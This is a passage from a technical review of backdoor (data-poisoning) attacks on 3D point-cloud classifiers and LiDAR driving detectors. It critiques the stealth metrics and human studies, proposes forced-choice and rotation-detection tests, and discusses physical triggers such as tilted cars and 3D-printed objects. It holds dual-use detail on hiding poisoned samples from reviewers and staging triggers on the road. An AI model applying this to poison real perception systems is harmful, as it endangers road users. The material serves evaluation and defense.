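The choice of measure can reverse how attacks rank. In Tang and colleagues' results for PointNet on ModelNet40, the IFGM attack stays slightly closer to the original than GeoA3 by Chamfer distance, but GeoA3 is eleven times closer by Hausdorff distance. Measuring curvature would help with the triggers in this report, because a warp changes curvature and a rotation does not. But a curvature score of zero would not show whether a person notices the new pose.

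None of these distances depends on where people look. Lou (2024), in *Hide in Thicket*, searches for regions where human vision is insensitive to changes and deforms the object there. Feng and colleagues hide their trigger in patches of irregular curvature for the same reason. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* measured a Chamfer distance of 0.1070 for Lou's attack, almost five times the next highest score in its comparison. Chamfer distance treats a movement among leaves the same as an equal movement on a smooth tabletop, so the high score may not reflect what people see.

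### Scoring how evenly the points lie

*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* presents UAtt3D, an attack that respaces the points to make the cloud look better than before, so it needs another kind of measure. The attack uses rays to choose new positions on the surface, so most of the points slide along it. Its Hausdorff distance of 0.0243 was the lowest of the five backdoor attacks compared.

The paper's supplement defines two measures of evenness. Cumulative uniformity deviation (CUD) counts the points Nᵢ(r) within a radius r of each point i, and compares each count with the cloud's average N̄(r):

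CUD = average of (Nᵢ(r) − N̄(r))² over all points and several radii

Four points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 have 2, 3, 3 and 2 points within a radius of 1, counting themselves, which gives a CUD of 0.25. If the first three points are moved to 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the counts become 3, 3, 3 and 1, and the CUD rises to 0.75.

The other measure, KUV, estimates density by placing a small Gaussian bump on every point and adding the bumps up, then averages that density over the points. Its full name includes the word "variance", but the printed formula is a plain average. It can still compare how evenly two clouds cover the same surface, because crowding raises the density at most of the points. It is less suitable for comparing different objects, because it also falls when an object is simply larger.

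On the real scans in ScanObjectNN, UAtt3D lowered CUD from 365 to 157 and KUV from 5.66 to 1.03, which makes the attacked clouds measurably more even than the clean ones. A victim could calculate CUD for every training object and look for a group of suspiciously even clouds under one label. How well this works would depend on how much CUD varies among clean objects.

### One warp, four Chamfer scores

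Four papers measured IRBA's warp with the same nominal settings. The table gives all the Chamfer scores in hundredths:

| Source | Coordinates | Rotation, ModelNet40 | IRBA, ModelNet40 | Rotation, ShapeNetPart | IRBA, ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Unit ball | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| *iBA* | −1 to 1 on each axis | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Feng and colleagues | Normalised, range not stated | 0.53 | 1.85 | 0.57 | 1.61 |
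| *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* | Unit cube | Not given | 2.09 | Not given | Not given |

Gao and colleagues' scores closely match those in *iBA*, except for IRBA's score on ShapeNetPart. Feng and colleagues' scores are about four times those in *iBA* in every column. Doubling all coordinates would quadruple squared distances, as would a constant multiplier of four in the code. Despite the difference in scale, both retests, in *iBA* and by Feng and colleagues, put IRBA's ShapeNetPart score only slightly below its ModelNet40 score. Gao and colleagues' 0.12 is therefore the outlier, and it is the only figure that supports their claim that IRBA has the lowest Chamfer distance on ShapeNetPart.

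The score of 2.09 probably has a different cause. Normalisation alone would lower it, since an object in a unit cube is about half as large as one in a unit ball. Squared distances would shrink to a quarter, so IRBA's 0.52 would become about 0.13.

The paper probably computed the Chamfer distance from unsquared distances. An average of squared distances cannot exceed the square of the largest distance. With UAtt3D's Hausdorff distance of 0.0243, the squared Chamfer distance summed over both directions could be at most 0.12 hundredths, but the paper reports 0.40 hundredths. Averaging over many objects loosens this limit, but hardly by a factor of three. The reported values are compatible if the distances are not squared.

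The size of IRBA's score also fits. Gao and colleagues' 0.52 hundredths corresponds to a typical distance between neighbours of 0.051 in a unit ball, or about 0.025 (2.5 hundredths) in a unit cube. That is close to the reported 2.09 hundredths if the paper averaged the two directions. But the supplement does not give its Chamfer formula. If its Hausdorff scores are also squared, the limit no longer applies, and a scale like Feng and colleagues' could explain the score instead. Chamfer scores are therefore safe to compare only within a single paper.

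### Asking viewers whether samples were modified

Gao and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned samples and showed them to 20 participants. Each participant rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that some of the samples had been modified, so a lower score means a less visible trigger.

| Dataset | Ball, rating | Rotation, rating | IRBA, rating | Ball, CD × 100 | Rotation, CD × 100 | IRBA, CD × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
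| ModelNet10 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| ModelNet40 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.14 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| ShapeNetPart | 4.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The ball trigger was obvious to viewers on every dataset, but whether the warp or the rotation looked less suspicious depended on the dataset. On ModelNet10, viewers found the warp less suspicious, although its Chamfer distance was almost four times as large as the rotation's. On ModelNet40, they found the rotation less suspicious. On ShapeNetPart, the warp had both the lower suspicion rating and the lower Chamfer distance, but the two measures no longer agree if the distance measured in *iBA* is the correct one.

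These gaps are small for a study of this size. Gao and colleagues do not report how much the ratings varied. If individual ratings varied by about one point, the average of 20 ratings would be uncertain by about 0.2, and the 0.3-point gap on ShapeNetPart could easily be due to chance.

A more basic problem is that the study gives no rating for sets of only clean samples. Even unaltered point clouds look rough and incomplete, so participants who expect tampering may suspect some of them. A score of 1.4 for the warp would be strong evidence that viewers could not see it if clean sets also scored 1.4, but would suggest that some viewers could see it if clean sets scored 1.0.

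Feng and colleagues followed the same protocol with two important changes. They showed each object from several viewpoints, and they put a clean reference beside the altered versions. Their 20 participants had all studied computer science and knew something about machine learning and computer vision. Each saw ten groups, one per object class, with five altered versions in random order:

| Trigger | Average rating |
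|---|---|
| Ball of extra points | 4.79 |
| IRBA | 4.05 |
| 10° rotation | 3.33 |
| IBAPC | 2.76 |
| SPBA | 1.53 |

IRBA's score rose from 2.4 in Gao and colleagues' ModelNet40 test to 4.05, and the rotation's score rose from 1.9 to 3.33. The clean reference probably explains much of the increase, since it shows viewers the usual pose and proportions. The extra viewpoints may also have contributed. The comparison suggests that IRBA is "imperceptible" only to people who have no original to compare with.

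Chamfer distance ranks the triggers in a different order from people's suspicion ratings. On ModelNet40, Feng and colleagues measured Chamfer distances, in hundredths, of 0.41 for the ball, 0.53 for the rotation and 1.85 for IRBA, yet the ball was rated the most suspicious of the three. Hausdorff distance fits the ratings better here, as *iBA* reports 0.47 for the ball and 0.14 for IRBA.

Feng and colleagues' participants rated only altered versions, so the correct answer was always 5. A second clean copy hidden among them would have shown how often people suspect an untouched object. Without it, SPBA's score of 1.53 shows that its changes are less visible than its rivals' but does not show whether viewers could see them at all.

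Fan and colleagues say that human evaluation supports the stealth of IBAPC, which came second in Feng and colleagues' study. *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* states that people can easily tell the poisoned clouds of earlier attacks from the originals, and shows them side by side. Seeing the original makes the changes easier to spot, as does the clean reference in Feng and colleagues' study.

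### Asking viewers which cloud looks best

The study in *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* was much larger. Each of its ten questions named an object, such as an airplane or a toilet, and showed four point clouds of it. One came from UAtt3D, and the other three were clean or came from other attacks. Participants chose the cloud they thought was "the best and of the highest quality".

| Source of the cloud | Times chosen | Questions that included it | Share (%) |
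|---|---|---|---|
| UAtt3D | 1,419 | 1,760 | 80.6 |
| Clean | 170 | 880 | 19.3 |
| IBAPC | 78 | 1,056 | 7.4 |
| Ball of extra points | 19 | 352 | 5.4 |
| IRBA | 15 | 352 | 4.3 |
| GeoA3 | 28 | 880 | 3.2 |
| Lou's attack | 23 | 880 | 2.6 |
| AdvPC | 8 | 880 | 0.9 |

The totals imply 176 participants, if each answered all ten questions. Half of the questions contained no clean cloud, so participants could only choose between attacked ones. The plain rotation trigger was not in any question.

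The question measures preference. A person might see at once that a chair's points have been rearranged and still choose it as the best-looking chair. Viewers chose UAtt3D 80.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four clouds, which means they could usually tell it apart from the other clouds on the screen. The paper nevertheless takes the high share as evidence of stealth.

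People who see a difference between a clean and a poisoned point cloud may not recognise the poisoned one as tampered with. Someone who has never seen the dataset might assume that even spacing is normal and that the clean cloud is defective. A reviewer who knows that the dataset's clean clouds have irregular spacing could use the same visible difference to find the poisoned samples.

### What a reviewer of the dataset would see

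Gao and colleagues' participants and those who judged UAtt3D looked at a few objects in isolation. Someone checking a training set has more information, including the standard pose. A cabinet turned by 10° looks ordinary by itself, but it stands out in a grid of others that all face the same way. Feng and colleagues gave viewers some of this information by providing a reference, and the rotation's rating rose as a result.

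Wrong labels are an even stronger clue. In the usual attack, the poisoned samples come from other classes, so a bed or a car may be in the toilet folder. ModelNet40 has an average of 246 training objects per class. At Gao and colleagues' poisoning rate of 10%, the attacker adds 984 objects to the target class, so about 80% of an average-sized folder is mislabeled. At the 2% rate in *iBA*, the share is still 44%, and a reviewer who opened ten random objects from the folder would have about a 0.3% chance of seeing only correctly labeled ones.

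An attack can have a perfect Chamfer score and a perfect rating from viewers and still leave hundreds of visibly mislabelled objects in one place in the dataset. Someone reviewing the data may blame careless labelling, but deleting or relabelling the objects would still remove the backdoor's training examples. Clean-label attacks avoid this problem, and people may never review very large datasets manually.

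Simple software could also detect a fixed rotation without using labels. Seen from above, a cabinet twice as wide as it is deep fills a rectangle aligned with the axes. After a 10° turn about the vertical, the smallest aligned rectangle that contains it has 43% more area than the cabinet's footprint. A program could fit the smallest rectangle at any angle around each object, then plot those angles for the whole dataset. In an aligned dataset, most box-shaped objects would cluster at 0°, and the poisoned ones would form a second peak at 10°. For a forward or sideways tilt, the program would do the same with a side view.

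Such a program would get little information from round vases, and it would not work on data with random poses, where an orientation trigger is weak anyway. A warp is harder to find this way because there is no single angle to look for.

### A forced choice against chance

*IAP* (2025), which describes a nearly invisible patch for fooling image classifiers, reports a study of altered photographs that comes closer to a proper detection test. Each of 28 participants saw 20 pairs of images, with one clean and one altered image in each pair. They could answer that the left image was altered, the right one was, both looked clean or both looked altered. Participants identified the altered image 94.5% of the time for an older attack, MPGD, and 4.2% of the time for the new patch.

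The answer "both look clean" makes the 4.2% hard to interpret. Someone guessing evenly among the four answers would be right 25% of the time, so 4.2% mainly shows that people were unwilling to say that either image didn't look clean. A participant with a faint but correct suspicion would probably choose "both look clean", which the study would count as a failure to detect.

A forced choice removes this option. For point clouds, the test could work as follows:

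1. Show a clean cloud and an altered one side by side, in random order, and let the viewer turn both.
2. Ask which one has been altered, and require an answer even if the viewer is unsure.
3. Compare the share of correct answers with the 50% that pure guessing would give.

If viewers see the change in a share p of the pairs and guess on the rest, they will be right in a share p + (1 − p)/2. A score of 55% then means they saw the change in 10% of pairs, and a score of 75% means they saw it in half. With 20 viewers and 20 pairs each, viewers who only guessed would score between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time. The uncertainty is somewhat larger in practice, because answers from the same viewer or about the same object tend to agree. Supporting a claim of imperceptibility would therefore require more answers than any of the small rating studies collected.

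The test should use two kinds of pairs. If both clouds show the same object, as in Feng and colleagues' study, the test measures whether a change is visible next to the original. If they show different objects from the same class, it measures whether a reviewer could find the change without the original. With either kind, half of the viewers could first study 50 clean objects in their standard pose. Comparing the two halves would show how much an orientation trigger depends on viewers not knowing that pose.

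The test should also cover several strengths of each trigger. Zhao and colleagues call rotations of up to 2.8° about each axis imperceptible, but the rating studies used only 10°, and networks can learn much smaller fixed rotations. Testing the pairs at 1.25°, 2.5°, 5° and 10° would show whether any of the angles networks can learn are too small for people to see.

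## Real scans, physical objects and driving data

Most results so far come from points sampled over complete CAD models. Self-driving cars instead use LiDAR, a laser scanner that sends pulses in a fixed pattern of directions and records where each one hits a surface.

A LiDAR scan covers only the sides of a car that face the scanner. The number of points falls roughly with the square of the distance, because the beams spread apart both horizontally and vertically. If the beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, the rear of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high receives about 1,100 points at 10 m, 280 at 20 m and 70 at 40 m. Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, point out that pedestrians and cyclists receive far fewer points than cars. Vehicles stand upright on the road but can face any direction.

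A scan records only the surfaces facing the scanner, so rotating the recorded points is different from turning the car. For example, a distant scanner directly behind a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide records only its rear. If an attacker rotates the recorded points by 10°, the cloud still contains only the rear. If the car itself turns by 10°, about 30% of the points come from one side. A network that learned the trigger from edited scans may therefore respond differently to a real car turned by the same angle.

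### Results on recorded scans

*Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* compared the main triggers on CAD models and on objects from KITTI's driving scans. The poisoning rate was 5%. Averaged over six networks, the attack success rates were:

| Trigger | ModelNet10 ASR (%) | ModelNet40 ASR (%) | KITTI ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of extra points | 99.6 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Rotation | 94.1 | 88.1 | 78.0 |
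| IRBA | 88.2 | 80.7 | 74.2 |
| iBA | 92.9 | 92.7 | 96.5 |

Rotation and IRBA's warp are weaker on KITTI but still work on most objects. Objects already in the target class probably don't inflate these success rates, because the ball's ASR on PointNet dropped to 0.03% after SOR removed the ball.

The paper's main text does not give the axis of the rotation trigger. If the trigger turned vehicles about the vertical axis, the result is surprisingly high, because a fixed turn can't be detected when vehicles already face all directions equally often. The trigger may have tilted the vehicles instead, or most of them may have been lined up with the road, which would make a turn detectable.

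iBA did best of the three transformation triggers on KITTI but was fragile under augmentation. With PointNet, its ASR fell from 86.1% to 75.4% after SOR, stayed at 75.9% with rotations of up to 20° about one axis, and dropped to 11.1% with full rotations about all three. IRBA still reached 50.3% at that point. But a driving company has little reason to train on upside-down cars, and this step also cost the iBA network about eight points of clean accuracy.

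*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* reports an ASR of 91.3% for its own attack, UAtt3D, against DGCNN on ScanObjectNN's indoor scans. DGCNN's clean accuracy stayed at 81.5%. The paper's supplement gives no ScanObjectNN results for rotation, NRBdoor or IRBA.

High attack success rates on ScanObjectNN may reflect the networks' poor accuracy on real scans. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) gives this explanation for its finding that test-time attacks transferred better between networks on ScanObjectNN than on ModelNet40. Poor accuracy cannot explain UAtt3D's result, however, because the clean network misclassified only 18.5% of the objects, while the attack sent 91.3% to a single label.

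### Turning and tilting a vehicle

Rotation about the vertical axis is a poor trigger in traffic because vehicles turn this way all the time. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, a car 17 m ahead points 10° away from the scanner's heading. A backdoor that responded to this angle would often fire by accident. Parsons and Li treat heading as a disturbance their trigger has to withstand. While optimising the trigger, they rotate it together with each object so that it appears at many angles.

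Detectors, which are networks that find the objects in a scene and draw a box around each one, are also usually trained on rotations well beyond a 10° trigger. Common KITTI recipes for detectors such as PointPillars and SECOND rotate each scene about the vertical by a random angle of up to 45° in either direction, rescale it by up to 5%, and mirror half of the scenes from left to right.

These recipes do not tilt the scene. Mirroring turns a left lean into a right lean but keeps the poisoned label, so the network may learn both as triggers. The usual box label contains a position, three dimensions and one angle, the heading. It does not record tilt, so searching the labels would not find the tilted cars.

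Li and colleagues used a tilted car to motivate their attack but tested it on CAD models. On real roads, hills and ramps produce the same tilt. A car starting up a ramp is tilted relative to one on level ground, although two cars on the same slope are not tilted relative to each other. A 10° tilt requires a gradient of about 18%, as on a steep garage ramp, whereas a 2.5° tilt requires 4.4%.

An attacker thus faces a trade-off between large and small tilts. Tilting a parked car with a 2.7 m wheelbase by 10° requires raising one axle 47 cm, while a 2.5° tilt requires only 12 cm. The small tilt is easier to stage, but ordinary roads would activate the backdoor by accident more often. Distance matters less for the large tilt. At 40 m, the rear of the car in the earlier example spans only about five rows of points, yet a 10° tilt still moves its top edge 26 cm forwards or backwards relative to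 its bottom edge.

### Stretching and reshaping a vehicle

Detectors work in metres and do not rescale each object to a unit ball, so a uniform enlargement, which preprocessing cancels for a classifier, would remain in the data. But real vehicles vary in both size and proportions. A hatchback 3.6 m long and 1.5 m high has a length-to-height ratio of 2.4, while a saloon 4.9 m long and 1.45 m high has a ratio of 3.4. A car stretched by 20% would be hard for a network to distinguish from a different model, and some unmodified cars would have the same proportions as the trigger.

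Shear is more distinctive but much harder to produce physically. The NRBdoor matrix discussed earlier narrows a right angle to 73°, and an attacker would have to rebuild the car's body to achieve this.

A spinning scanner can slightly distort the recorded shape of a moving car even without an attack. At ten turns per second, the beams take about 7 milliseconds to sweep along a 4.5 m car passing 10 m to the side. At a relative speed of 30 m/s, the car moves 21 cm in that time, so the scan shows it about 5% too long or too short. Driving software uses the scanning vehicle's trajectory to correct scans for that vehicle's motion. *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* describes an attack that spoofs this trajectory, which moves the recorded points without adding any. The attack targets networks that are already trained, so the paper shows a possible way to deliver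 a transformation trigger but does not test a backdoor.

A smooth warp requires a reshaped or specially made object. *iBA* proposes 3D printing one, and credits Gao and colleagues with the same idea. Size limits this approach, since a chair could plausibly be printed but a car would need new bodywork. iBA's average Hausdorff distance on ModelNet10 is 0.14, in coordinates that run from −1 to 1. For an object that fills this range, the largest deviation is about 7% of its length, or 7 cm on a chair 1 m tall and 31 cm on a car 4.5 m long.

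A printed object's trigger also has to survive scanning. Bian and colleagues point out that each scan samples the surface anew, so only changes to the surface itself are useful in a physical attack. This is a problem for UAtt3D, which mainly slides points along the surface. Its success on ScanObjectNN came from editing the point clouds after the scan.

### A simulated scan of a printed object

Bian and colleagues tested this idea in simulation. They removed outliers from iBA's poisoned ModelNet10 clouds, joined the remaining points into a mesh, and resampled the mesh in two ways. They imitated a handheld scanner by taking 1,024 points evenly from the whole surface, and LiDAR by taking points from ten evenly spaced horizontal layers.

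| Input | Clean accuracy (%) | iBA's ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original digital clouds | 94.0 | 99.5 |
| Handheld-like scan | 85.0 | 66.1 |
| LiDAR-like scan | 41.5 | 89.9 |

The drop to 66.1% suggests that iBA's trigger lies partly in the arrangement of the points and partly in the shape of the surface. A new scan removes the original arrangement but keeps much of the shape.

The 89.9% for LiDAR is harder to interpret, because the network also misclassified 58.5% of the clean objects. It may have given some triggered objects the target label, "table", only because it classifies layered scans poorly. Bian and colleagues do not report how many clean layered scans received that label. Even if every mistake went to "table" and the network recognised every real table, only about 70% of the clean objects would have received the label, so the trigger probably has some effect. For the handheld-like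 scan, the same calculation gives at most about 26%, which makes its 66.1% stronger evidence that the trigger works.

The LiDAR simulation also differs from real scans in a major way, since its layers go all the way around the object, while a real scanner records only the near side. Bian and colleagues acknowledge this and call the experiments preliminary. They suggest fog, or the point pattern typical of a particular scanner, as possible physical triggers, but tested neither.

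### Backdoors against driving detectors

No published backdoor against 3D detectors seems to work by rotating, stretching or warping an object's existing points. Parsons and Li's survey of attacks on LiDAR detectors describes none. The closest may be BadLiDet, which puts small perturbations into raw point clouds, but Parsons and Li do not say whether these move existing points. They also mention no such attack on segmenters, networks that label every point in a scene, but segmenters are outside the survey's main subject.

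Most of the attacks they list attach something to the object or change another signal. *MOBA* (2025) uses a material chosen for how it reflects laser light. *BadFusion* (2024) puts its trigger in the camera image of a system that combines a camera with LiDAR. It explains that earlier attacks needed 3D triggers large enough to remain visible in sparse scans.

Parsons and Li's own attack adds a cluster of 250 optimised points, which they copy four times with slight noise. They added it to cars in 16 of 3,260 training scenes and left all the labels correct. After training, PointPillars detected 63% of pedestrians and 83% of cyclists as cars when they carried the cluster. With a random ball of the same number of points, the rates were 29% and 55%, so a large group of extra points is disruptive even without optimisation. The attack also lowered the detector's average precision on clean scenes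 by 6.1 points. Parsons and Li inserted the points in software and left a physical test to future work.

Triggers that add points are more practical on the road, because an attacker can attach an object to a pedestrian or a car more easily than reshape either. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) argues that noise, occlusion and deformation in real scans make triggers easy to hide. But this variation also hinders an attacker whose trigger is a deformation, since many correctly labelled objects are deformed in similar ways.

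### Reconstruction instead of classification

Yang and colleagues tested existing triggers on autoencoders that reconstruct shapes. The attacker wants the network to reconstruct any object containing the trigger as one chosen shape, such as a monitor. They used CAD models and a poisoning rate of 10%, and assumed the attacker controls training. The table gives the Chamfer distance from the network's output to the target shape, multiplied by 1,000, so lower values mean a more successful attack. The second column gives the same networks' error when reconstructing clean objects.

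| Dataset | Error on clean objects | Ball | IRBA | iBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet10 | 5.4 to 5.8 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| ModelNet40 | 4.9 to 5.7 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| ShapeNetPart | 4.2 to 5.9 | 1.6 | 22.1 | 4.7 |

IRBA gives the attacker the least control on all three datasets. On ShapeNetPart, its output is almost four times as far from the target as a normal reconstruction is from its original. A high success rate in classification therefore doesn't guarantee control over a reconstructed shape.

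Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original geometry that remains in a triggered object. A classifier only has to output the target label, but an autoencoder has to replace the whole shape, and a gently warped chair retains most of the information needed to reconstruct a chair. When they reduced IRBA's anchors from 16 to 12, which strengthens the warp, the output moved from the original shape towards the target.

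They also added a training penalty that removes information about the original object from the network's internal code. This reduced IRBA's distance on ShapeNetPart from 22.1 to 13.8, still far above the 1.6 for the ball. They did not test a rotation trigger. Their training already rotated objects about the vertical axis, which would probably weaken a trigger that turns objects about that axis.
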